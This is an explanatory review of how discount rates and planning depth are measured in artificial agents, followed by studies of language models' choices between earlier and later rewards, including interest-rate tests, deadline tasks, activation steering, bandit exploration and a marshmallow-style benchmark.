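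Every agent in the table except the planner will wait if the delayed reward is large enough. The long-term rate maximiser starts waiting at 4.7 units, the hyperbolic discounter at 10.2, and the rule-follower and the exponential discounter at 12. The planner never waits, because the reward arrives after its planning window has closed.

### Planning depth or steep discounting

A steep enough discounter would also refuse 100 units, so refusing them doesn't show that an agent is a limited planner. An exponential discounter with a k of 0.5 per second would require nearly 900 billion units to wait the extra 55 seconds.

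A better test is to find the longest delay the agent accepts for rewards of several sizes. Suppose the alternative is always one unit after 5 seconds. The exponential discounter with k = 0.045 waits up to 60 seconds for 12 units, 111 seconds for 120 and 162 seconds for 1,200, so each tenfold increase in reward adds about 51 seconds. An agent following the short-term rate rule waits up to 1 minute, 10 minutes and 100 minutes for the same rewards. A planner that looks 60 seconds ahead waits no more than 60 seconds for any of them. If the longest accepted delay stays the same as the reward grows, that is good evidence of limited planning depth.

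Planning depth is measured in steps, so a tester could also divide the same 60 seconds into more steps, for example by requiring extra button presses. This can put the reward beyond a planner's depth without changing the delay. The test would not distinguish a planner from an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, because that agent's γ also applies per step.

A simulated trust game shows how an observer could easily mistake a short planning horizon for impulsiveness. In this kind of game, an investor repeatedly hands money to a trustee, who decides how much of the proceeds to return. In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015), a trustee with a planning horizon of 2 exploited the investor too early because it did not look far enough ahead, and it built up much less trust than one that planned further. Earlier methods could not handle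 long horizons and would have treated this trustee as normal.

An agent might also plan fully on some decisions and only one step ahead on others. Abels and colleagues fit this mixture to language models, along with a discount factor. Such an agent would show no sharp limit, but how often it chose to wait would level off below 100% however large the reward became.

### Fitting in one task and predicting in another

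The fourth column of the table comes from a two-stage test. The tester measures a discount rate in a self-control task, then uses it to predict choices in a patch task, as in the monkeys' two-task experiment. The example below shows how to choose numbers that make the prediction informative.

In the self-control task, the agent chooses between one unit after 5 seconds and L units after 60 seconds, with 30 seconds between trials. The tester raises L until the agent switches. An agent following the short-term rate rule compares 1/5 with L/60, so it switches at L = 12.

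A tester who believes that the agent discounts exponentially will look for the k that makes the two options equal at that point:

$$e^{-5k}=12\,e^{-60k}\quad\Rightarrow\quad k=\frac{\ln 12}{55}\approx 0.045\text{ per second}$$

The fit is perfect, although the agent doesn't discount.

In the patch task, the agent has just collected one unit. It can stay 55 seconds for two more, or leave and collect one unit after 35 seconds (the 30-second interval plus the 5-second delay). With k = 0.045, staying is worth 2e^(−55k) = 0.17 and leaving is worth e^(−35k) = 0.21, so the tester predicts that the agent will leave. An exponential discounter stays only if its k is below ln 2/20, or 0.035.

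The rule-follower stays because two units in 55 seconds is 2.2 a minute, while one unit in 35 seconds is 1.7. Staying also gives a better long-term rate, at three units every 90 seconds, or 2.0 a minute, compared with 1.7 for always leaving.

| Agent | Switches at | Exponential k fitted to the switch | Prediction from that k | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter, k = 0.045 | 12 units | 0.045 | Leaves | Leaves |
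| Short-term rate rule | 12 units | 0.045 | Leaves | Stays |
| Hyperbolic discounter, k = 1 | 10.2 units | 0.042 | Leaves | Stays |
| Long-term rate maximiser | 2.6 units | 0.017 | Stays | Stays |

The result also holds if the tester assumes that the agent discounts the whole stream of later trials, not only the next reward. A switch at 12 units then implies a k of about 0.041. With that k, always leaving is worth 0.32 and always staying 0.25, so a discounter should still leave.

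Staying is inconsistent with the fitted exponential curve but not with every kind of discounting. A hyperbolic discounter compares 2/(1 + 55k) with 1/(1 + 35k), and the first is larger for every k, so it stays. An agent that discounts with a mixture of a steep and a shallow exponential, which Kane and colleagues fitted to rats, can also switch at 12 units and then stay.

The hyperbolic discounter becomes the rule itself as k grows. In the self-control task, it switches at

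$$L=\frac{1+60k}{1+5k}$$

which is 10.2 units when k is 1, 11.8 when k is 10 and 11.98 when k is 100. It approaches 12 without reaching it, because the 1 in A/(1 + kd) matters less and less. No patch task can separate a rule from a formula that has turned into the same rule.

Very short delays can distinguish the rule from a hyperbola with a moderate k. If the tester cuts the delays to 0.5 and 6 seconds, the rule-follower still switches at 12 units, because the ratio of the delays is unchanged. The hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 now switches at 4.7. With k = 100 it switches at 11.8, which few experiments could distinguish from 12.

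### Why the 25- and 50-cent task cannot separate them

Carter and colleagues' patch task, with 25 cents for staying and 25 for leaving, fails as a test of this kind. As explained earlier, a rule-follower and an exponential discounter, however steep, both take whichever of two equal rewards comes sooner. The same applies to any patch task with two equal rewards, including the one in which Stephens and Anderson first found the patch effect. To make the two agents disagree, the tester needs a larger reward for staying and a longer wait for it. If staying brings A₂ after T₂ seconds and leaving brings A₁ after T₁, the amounts must satisfy

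$$\frac{T_2}{T_1}<\frac{A_2}{A_1}<e^{k(T_2-T_1)}$$

where k is the rate fitted in the self-control task. The rule-follower then stays and the fitted discounter leaves. In the worked example the limits are 1.57 and 2.47, and the ratio of the amounts is 2, near the middle. A modest error in timing would not reverse either prediction.

Diminishing value could still distort the result. If the agent valued two units only 1.4 times as much as one, it would leave even if it were following a rule. It would also have switched far above 12 units in the self-control task, so an unusually high switch point there should make the tester suspect diminishing value.

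A bias to stay, like the pigeons', could cause the opposite error, making a discounter look like a rule-follower. The tester can check for such a bias with a second patch task in which staying 55 seconds brings only one more unit. All four agents in the last table should then leave, because leaving brings the same amount 20 seconds sooner and gives the better long-term rate. An agent that stays in both patch tasks probably has a bias.

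### Controls

The test also has to correctly classify agents whose workings are already known. A designer can train some agents with γ = 0.956 per second, which corresponds to k = 0.045, on both task formats and many combinations of amounts and delays. The designer can build other agents to follow the short-term rate rule or plan to a fixed depth. Someone who doesn't know which agent is which then runs the tests and classifies the agents.

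Such a control can reveal errors in the tester's formulas. An agent trained with this γ discounts the whole stream of later trials, and taking the small reward also brings the next trial sooner, so the agent should switch at 14.8 units in the self-control task, not 12. The formula for a single choice would give a k of 0.049, about 9% too high. The error is small here, but the tester might not notice it without an agent whose discount rate is known.

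A separate group of agents should train with the same γ on self-control tasks alone, then face the patch task with learning switched off. These agents have been trained with discounting but have no experience of patches. If they stay, a tester can't treat staying as proof that an unknown agent was trained without discounting. If they leave as predicted, there is more reason to trust the test. Testing several agents from different random starting points is more informative than repeating the test many times with one, since a trained policy may make the same choice every time.

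The last control checks whether the agent understood the delays. The agent should choose one unit after 5 seconds over one unit after 60, and three units after 5 seconds over one unit after the same delay. An agent that gets these choices wrong should not be given any of the tests above. Across a wider range of offers, the agent should choose the later reward less often as the delay grows and more often as the reward grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested did not show this pattern. A fitting program will still return a k for such a model, so the check has to come before the fit.

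The tester should also confirm that an artificial agent receives the inter-trial interval as an input and that the interval affected its choices in at least some training tasks. Otherwise, the agent's failure to respond to the interval is no evidence about how it weighs the future.

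## How patient language models appear when asked to choose between dated rewards

A language model is a program trained first to continue text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers test its patience much as they test people's, by asking whether it would take some money now or more money later. The model never receives the money or waits for it, so the test measures only how it responds to a written description of a delay.

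### From a switch point to a yearly rate

Suppose a model takes $100 now over $104 in a year, but takes $106 in a year over $100 now. It switches at some amount X between $104 and $106. For a delay of T years, the yearly rate that makes the two options equal is

$$r=\frac{\ln(X/100)}{T}$$

If a model prefers $100 now until the later reward reaches $105, its exponential discount rate k is 4.9% per year when the delay is a year and 59% per year when it is a month. Since one switch point fits any kind of discount curve, researchers repeat the question with several delays.

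In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. Each model answered 240 different offers 20 times each, with the order of the options swapped in half of the repetitions. They then looked for the yearly discount rate that best predicted each model's choices.

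The discount rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At these rates, GPT-5 mini would give up $100 now for about $104 in a year, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would require about $112. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model and version | All spans | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
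| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 5.5% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.82 |
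| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |

Fish and colleagues collected these answers between December 2024 and January 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested.

The reliability score measures how well a single discount rate describes a model's choices. At each offer, a chooser with a fixed rate would take the later sum either always or never. The score is 1 minus the average gap between that pattern and the model's choices. A perfectly consistent model scores 1 and a model choosing at random scores about 0.5, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.80 should be compared with 0.5 rather than 0. Newer models generally scored higher.

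A model could also produce an odd discount rate because it can't do compound interest. To check, the researchers added a sentence giving the user's yearly interest rate, from 1% to 20%, and offered sums close to the point where the correct choice switches. The 15 models that took this test chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. The sixteenth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was no longer available. Bad arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in the table.

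Fish and colleagues also told six of the models the user's name, using 36 names in all. The names had no significant effect overall, and differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in discount rates. This is a fairly weak test, since a user's name has little relevance to the choice.

### Rates at different time spans

A model with a constant discount rate would show the same rate at every time span. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come close, with rates that vary by less than one percentage point between one month and five years. Other models depart from a constant rate in different ways. The one-month rate was the highest for nine of the 16 models, and the five-year rate was the highest for another five.

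Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate falls the most, from 24.8% at one month to 9.0% at five years. A hyperbola fits these figures badly, even though falling rates are typical of hyperbolic discounting. With k = 0.13 per year, the hyperbola gives about 12.6%, 12.2% and 10.0% for the three longer spans, close to the measured rates, but only 12.9% for one month.

Fish and colleagues suggest that a model may instead allow for the trouble of arranging a later payment. A flat charge of $1 plus 11% interest a year would give annual rates of 23%, 13% and 12% for the three shorter spans, close to the measured 24.8%, 12.4% and 12.0%. It would give 11% for five years, which is somewhat too high. The flat charge raises the annual rate most at one month because little interest builds up in that time.

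Round numbers may also affect the measured rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o have one-month rates between 12.1% and 12.7%, which all correspond to switching to the later reward at about $101. A model that followed a simple rule of waiting a month for at least one extra dollar would produce the same result.

### Patient on a questionnaire, impatient in a search

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had a discount rate, k, of 0.0025 per day. Qwen3-8B, about twice the size, had a k of 0.0016, as did a Claude model and a Gemini model. In a 1999 study by Kirby, Petry and Bickel, people who did not use drugs had a k of about 0.013, five to eight times as high.

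The models look patient only in comparison with people. With a k of 0.0016, $100 in 30 days is worth about $95 now, compared with $72 for people. At a yearly rate of 5%, typical of the models in EconEvals, it would be worth $99.60. The questionnaire therefore implies discounting roughly ten times as steep as EconEvals does. Part of the gap may arise because the questionnaire's fixed offers can only narrow k to a broad range. The studies also tested different sets of models.

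Rios-Sialer and colleagues then searched for each switch point directly. They kept the immediate sum from each question and varied the later one, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model's answer changed. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018 per day, which is seven times its questionnaire figure and above the figure for people. No people took part in the search, so this result doesn't show that the model is less patient than they are. The model's measured patience also changes so much with the method that it is a poor guide to how the model will choose elsewhere.

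When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it had a switch point on only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing immediate access to the money. A hyperbolic discounter would make that choice only with a k above 2.7 per day, more than a thousand times the questionnaire's estimate.

A model's written reasons don't always match its choices. In one test, researchers asked Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user. It chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, then chose the delayed reward when the amount rose to $925. Both times, it gave reasons for taking the immediate money.

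*Sparks of Rationality* varied the delay before the later payment and the percentage added to it. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it needed a smaller addition at longer delays to choose the later payment as often as it did at shorter ones. No curve on which value falls with delay can produce that pattern. Qwen3-8B needed a larger addition for longer delays, as expected, but discounted only weakly over short ones.

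### Telling a model to think ahead

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tried to change models' patience with an instruction. They showed 12 models a list of eight choices and asked each model for the number of the first choice where it would take the later payment. From that number they calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. This scale is too coarse to separate models with rates like those in EconEvals, because even its highest value, 0.95 over four weeks, means a rate of about 67% a year.

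The researchers told each model to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their answers by nearly as much as the scale allowed. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They also chose later payments when playing a finance minister and earlier ones when imagining a national disaster.

The other ten models largely failed to follow the instruction. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer on every trial regardless of the prompt, so their consistency is not good evidence of a stable preference. Llama3-8b gave scattered answers to the same question.

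Mazyaki and colleagues found that GPT-4o often discounted future rewards more steeply when told to be future-oriented. In EconEvals, by Fish and colleagues, the same November 2024 version applied a stated interest rate correctly 98% of the time. The answer format may explain the difference, since Mazyaki and colleagues allowed only a number, while Fish and colleagues asked for an explanation. A precise rate is also easier to follow than a vague instruction to look ahead.

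### Rewards that arrive after the deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also checked whether 30 models take account of when a reward arrives. They offered each model a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000), and most prompts stated a deadline by which the choice had to pay off. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so a discounter with any k should take it.

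Each model answered 960 versions of the question, which also varied the setting, the labels and the order of the options. The table shows how often four models picked the ten-year reward.

| Deadline | Rewards that arrive in time | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $20,000 only | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | $20,000 only | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
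| 5 years | $20,000 only | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | Both | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 years | Both | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the July 2025 version that the researchers studied most closely, chose the impossible reward about half the time. With a two-year deadline, it changed its answer every time the researchers swapped the order of the options, usually picking the first one, so it wasn't guessing. The size of the reward made almost no difference. The older Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year reward more often as the deadline moved from one year to five, as if it were matching a longer deadline to a longer-term option without checking whether the money would arrive in time.

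Only large commercial models did well. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time when the deadline was between one and five years. Most of the open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models passed by using a simple cutoff, taking the early reward for any deadline under ten years and the late one otherwise. The switch at ten years is weak evidence for this, because the late reward arrives at ten years and a model that reasoned correctly would switch there too. Moving the late reward to seven years would distinguish between the two explanations.

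The stronger evidence comes from longer deadlines. At 20 and 50 years, when both rewards would arrive in time, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to choose according to the order of the options, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not.

The two smaller Claude models' choices also depended on the order of the options when the prompt gave no deadline. Offered $20,000 in six months or $100,000 in ten years, Haiku 4.5 chose the later reward every time it was listed second but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. A chooser should prefer the earlier reward only if its discount rate is above 17% a year. EconEvals fitted a rate of 5.5% to Haiku 4.5, which predicts that it would always choose the later reward, in either order.

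Order effects also appear in choices about risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that changing an option's position could change how strongly a model favoured it.

### A direction for "long term" inside the network

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also studied which parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's network affected its choices. One of their methods was activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, then copies the internal values of one component from the first run into the second. If the answer changes, that component helps to determine the choice.

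This and three other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, the upper half of the network. The attention component in layer 24, which moves information between parts of the text, had an especially strong effect. Within these layers, time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered groups. The network seemed to turn this information into a choice at the point where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

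To change the model's choices, they then trained a simple classifier to tell short-term from long-term options using the network's internal values. This gave them a direction from short-term to long-term. Adding a multiple of that direction while the model ran raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of up to 3.4, which would take the chance of that answer from 54% to 80% in a typical choice. Subtracting it pushed the model towards short-term answers. Larger multiples made the model's writing worse.

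These results are good evidence that the network represents how far in the future an outcome is and that this representation can influence its answers. They don't show that the network contains a discount rate, because the steering experiment measured only the odds of long-term and short-term answers, not how much extra money makes up for each further month of delay. In open-ended writing, steering moved the model from dealing with urgent problems to discussing strategy. A direction that represented long-term subject matter, but no trade-off between money and time, could have the same effect.

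Switch points could show whether steering lowers a model's discount rate or just makes the later option more attractive. Suppose a model's rate is 6% a year, so that it switches from $100 now to a later reward at $100.50 in a month or $135 in five years. If steering halves the rate, those amounts should fall to $100.25 and $116. If it just makes the later option more attractive, both should fall by the same percentage.

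There are two other reasons for caution. First, the same layers also carried information about whether a chain of arithmetic contained mistakes, so they are not specific to time. Second, the detailed results come from one small model whose choices often ignored the deadline. In patching tests on other Qwen3 models, copying a single attention component had much less effect in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters than in the smallest ones.

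### A preference, a textbook answer or a default for the user

Money is an awkward reward for measuring patience because people can save and borrow it. Someone who can do both at 5% a year should take $106 in a year over $100 now, however impatient they are. They can borrow $100 today, spend it, and repay $105 out of the $106. A good financial adviser would therefore answer these questions by comparing the offered return with the going interest rate, without needing to know how patient the client is.

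The larger models in EconEvals may be doing something similar. The models choose on a user's behalf, and 14 of the 16 have rates between 3.8% and 7.5%, about what a saver might hope to earn from deposits, bonds or shares. When the prompt includes a different rate, the models use that instead. On the one trial in 20 when Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month, its explanation mentioned the effort of keeping track of a future payment and the chance that the user would forget to claim it. This explanation fits the fixed charge that the model's rates suggest, though it may not reveal the real cause of the choice.

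Models also adjust to the user when they put a price on the user's time. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five newer models how much money would make up for a one-hour delay to an appointment, changing only the user's country. DeepSeek-v4-pro accepted an average of $2.30 for users in Africa and $6.60 for users in Europe. For that model and GLM-5.2, average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries, compared with less than 30% for a measure of how patient people in each country are. The price of an hour's wait reflects opportunity cost and is not a discount rate, but the result suggests that some models base the price on what they can infer about the user.

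These defaults can change with the wording of the question. Mistral-Large-3 gave different prices to different countries under two wordings, but $25 to all 193 countries under a third. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) found that putting the question in the first person could change a model's decision considerably. It also found that some models would accept €1 to wait ten hours, and that some would refuse €1,000 for no wait.

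It is hard to tell whether a model is imitating textbook answers or applying a default interest rate, because finance textbooks teach the same calculation. Imitation is easier to recognise when the model uses a familiar argument that doesn't fit the question. For example, Qwen3-4B cited possible inflation as a reason to take $31 today over $85 in a week. When Qwen3-8B played a heroin user and wrote out its reasoning, it chose the later payment on 22 of 27 questions and mentioned recovery and self-control. Real heroin users in the 1999 study were less patient than other people, so the model was probably repeating advice about addiction rather than imitating addicts' behaviour.

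Well-known test questions create a similar problem. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, based on a question from a 2002 review of research on time discounting. A model's training data probably included that question and an explanation of how people answer it, so a model that gives the usual human answer may be reproducing the explanation.

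The evidence that a model has a stable preference of its own is weaker. High reliability scores and the small effect of users' names support this view, but a model that applied a standard interest rate would also produce both results. Haiku 4.5's choices in the two studies are also evidence against it. Fish and colleagues leave open whether their rates hold in other contexts, and regard the scores mainly as a way to compare models with one another.

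A tester could check whether the model is assuming a default interest rate by telling it that the user's savings account pays 1% or 10%. If it is, the rate implied by its choices should move towards the account's rate, whereas a fixed discount rate applied to the dollar amounts would not change. The tester could then repeat the questions with something the user can't save or borrow, such as days free from pain. A model that still required 5% more for each year of delay would be discounting a reward that earns no interest.

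## Whether language agents' short-sightedness carries over from one task to another

A language agent is a language model that acts repeatedly, for example by using software tools, and sees the result of each action before taking the next. Such an agent can give up a larger total reward for reasons unrelated to delay. It may never try the better option, or it may work out the right action but take a different one. A discount rate measured with a questionnaire would not predict either mistake. *Sparks of Rationality* also found no regular discounting pattern in most of the models it tested, so many models have no clear rate to carry over.

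### Settling for the best option so far

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a game with 5, 10 or 20 buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. The prompt lists its earlier presses and their rewards. To do well, the model has to use some presses to try new buttons, because one of them may have a higher average.

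The models stopped trying new buttons too soon. Given ten buttons, the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 6.5 on average, and few new ones after the tenth press. The 2-billion version tried four. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 2.5. They mostly went back to whichever button had given the best rewards so far, which researchers call greedy choice.

The researchers then asked the largest model to follow the upper confidence bound, a standard method for this game. The method scores each button by its average payoff plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the button has been pressed, and always picks the button with the highest score. The model wrote out the method, calculated the scores and identified the right button on 87% of steps. When its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried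 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

Greedy choice looks like impatience, and a steep discounter would indeed neglect untried buttons, because anything it learns pays off only later. Suppose a familiar button always pays 0.6, and a new one always pays either 1 or 0, with equal chances. Trying the new button costs 0.1 on average now, and half the time it adds 0.4 to every later payoff. In a long game, the agent should try it if

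$$0.1<0.5\times 0.4\times\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds for any γ above 1/3. An agent that sticks to the familiar button could therefore have a γ below 1/3. It could also have a γ of 1 and ignore what it might learn, so greedy choice alone is no evidence of a discount rate.

Other results favour the second explanation. The upper confidence bound contains no discount factor, so a model that acted on its own calculations would have tried the new buttons however impatient it was. The smallest model also tended to press whichever button appeared most often in its history, up to 96% of the time, even if that button paid badly. Discounting can't explain this, because pressing a button that pays badly loses reward immediately. When the researchers had the models try every button at the start, the largest one came close to the standard method's score. That fits a failure to explore, although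 a steep discounter would also choose well once it had tried everything.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning, with the game's payoffs as the reward. The share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus during training for trying each new button raised the share from about 50% to 70%. The same kind of training raised the model's average score against a random opponent in noughts and crosses from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so the rates may not hold for newer agents.

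### Moves that don't follow from beliefs

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar mismatch inside a newer model, gpt-oss-20b. The model moved one square at a time through a 9 × 9 grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers used the network's activations to estimate what the model represented about its position, the key and the door. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. The belief-action gap is the difference in value between the best move for the estimated situation and the move the model made.

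Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move before reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning did not make the estimated situation more precise, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer picture of the grid. In three failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

The numbers depend on inferred values that fit poorly. These values correctly predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the better fit could explain part of the smaller gap.

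The gap also contains no discount factor, because the value of a situation already includes whatever later rewards the model takes into account. But it could mislead a tester who assumes that every move reflects the model's preferences. The tester would have to count walking into a wall as a strange preference, and a method that allows only for discounting would record it as impatience.

### Fitting discounting and shallow planning together

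Abels and colleagues designed their Preference-Behavior Model to separate what an agent values from how it makes mistakes. They fitted it to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each language model played three games with a scripted partner. In every round, both players receive ten tokens and pick a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number is a contribution that benefits both players. In the collective-risk game, contributions prevent a possible loss. In the common-pool game, the number is the effort spent harvesting a shared stock that can run out. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds and the partner's rule.

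The Preference-Behavior Model turns an agent's preferences into a probability for each choice as follows:

1. It values an outcome by the agent's own money, the partner's money, the gap between them and an environmental score, each with a fitted weight. The change in this value over one round is ΔU.
2. A full plan values an action at ΔU plus δ times the value of the best play that can follow, where δ is a discount factor per round.
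3. A one-step plan values the action at ΔU alone.
4. The agent uses the one-step plan on a share ω of its decisions and the full plan on the rest.
5. Under either plan, better actions are more likely but not certain. One number sets how reliably the agent picks them, and another makes it more or less likely to repeat its previous action.
6. On a share ε of decisions, called lapses, the agent picks at random.

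With eleven possible actions, the result is

$$P(a)=(1-\varepsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\right]+\frac{\varepsilon}{11}$$

An agent with δ = 0 behaves like one with ω = 1, since both consider only the current round. At intermediate values, discounting and one-step planning can lead to different choices. Suppose that in a public goods game the partner copies the agent's last contribution, and each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player. A token then costs the agent 0.4 now and brings it 0.8 in the next round. If δ is above 0.5, 0.8δ is more than 0.4, so an agent that wants only its own money should contribute all ten tokens in every round except the last. A one-step planner contributes nothing.

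If an agent contributes ten tokens in 70% of these rounds and none in the other 30%, an ω of 0.3 fits this pattern well. Ordinary choice noise would mostly produce amounts just below ten, and lapses would be scattered over all eleven amounts. Having eleven options therefore helps to identify ω.

Identifying δ is harder because, in this example, every value above 0.5 leads to the same contributions. The experiment varied the returns, which moves this cutoff between roughly 0.03 and 0.90, so choices across many games can narrow δ down. But an error-free agent would play these copying games the same way with a δ of 0.95 as with a δ of 1.

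Other games contain no information about δ or ω. In the last round, there is no future to plan for. If the partner always contributes the same amount in the public goods game, each contribution affects only its own round, and an agent that wants only its own money has nothing to plan. When the choices contain little information, the fitted values stay near the averages assumed before fitting, 0.8 for δ and 0.2 for ω. A fitted δ of about 0.8 could therefore mean mild discounting or no evidence either way.

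Abels and colleagues don't report fitted values of δ or ω for any model or game, or whether their procedure recovers the right values from simulated agents whose δ and ω are known. So we can't yet tell from their results whether these models discounted later rounds or ignored them. Removing discounting, one-step planning, noise, repetition and lapses all at once made predictions of new choices worse, but removing noise alone could explain that.

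The fitted models carried over between games. The researchers fitted them to one game and used them to predict choices in another without refitting. These predictions were generally at least as accurate as those of an ideal planner with the preferences that the prompt had told the language model to adopt. The collective-risk game was the best one to fit. This is encouraging, but all the fitted quantities were transferred together, so the preference weights could explain the accurate predictions even if δ was different in every game.

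The 15 one-off tests that were poor predictors of play measured social and environmental preferences, not patience. In those tests, the models valued a partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games they acted almost entirely for themselves. The mismatch remained in the final round, where neither δ nor ω has any effect, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

### One marshmallow now or two later

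*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat at once or wait for two. The agents all ran on one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each of 20 steps, the agent read in its prompt how many minutes had passed, then chose to eat or wait. Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2.

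Across 19,200 runs, the agent ate at the first opportunity in 12.5%, ate later in 11.6%, and waited to the end in 75.9%.

A fixed discount rate can't easily explain why agents gave in later. With 20 minutes to go, waiting is better if

$$2\gamma^{20}>1$$

which requires a γ above about 0.966 per minute. Each minute that passes makes the remaining wait shorter, so an agent that waits at the start has even more reason to wait afterwards. The same is true of a hyperbolic discounter. Either kind should eat immediately or not at all, yet almost half of the agents that ate did so after first choosing to wait. Random slips could produce this pattern. Even a 1% chance of eating at each of 20 steps adds up to 18% over a run.

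The researchers also changed features of the task that didn't affect the size or timing of the rewards. When agents could see what five others were doing, 75.4% waited to the end, compared with 76.3% when they were alone. When the prompt required them to question themselves before deciding, 74.1% waited, compared with 77.6% when questioning was optional. Both effects are small but statistically reliable, and the second is the opposite of what the researchers expected.

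Personas mattered far more. At any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for an agent told to act as a child than for one told to act as an adult. Agents told they craved sweets also gave in much more often than those told they were neutral. When the prompt specified neither an age nor an attitude to sweets, nearly all agents waited.

A single discount rate for the model therefore predicts very little here. It might describe how the model behaves in one role, but even that is doubtful. The original experiment is famous, so the model's training data probably includes many accounts of children who couldn't wait, and the model may have repeated those accounts when told to play a child.

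### Taking a job or waiting for a better one

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, estimated discount factors from a standard economic problem about job search. An unemployed worker receives a benefit b each day, along with one job offer at a random wage. The worker can accept and earn that wage every day from then on, or reject it and see another offer tomorrow. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage. At the lowest acceptable wage w*,

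$$w^*-b=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\times\text{average gain from the next offer}$$

where β is the discount factor per day, and an offer below w* counts as a gain of zero. Suppose the benefit is 50 and offers are 100 or 200 with equal chances. Accepting 100 gives up an average gain of 50, so the worker should take it if β is below 0.5 and hold out for 200 if β is higher.

Cook and colleagues gave open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters many wage offers and looked for the wage at which each model switched from rejecting to accepting. The smallest model accepted almost everything. Nearly all of the models sometimes took a wage below the benefit, which no discount factor can justify. Where the answers implied a β, a model's average estimate was usually between 0.2 and 0.8, and estimates for the same model and wording had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3.

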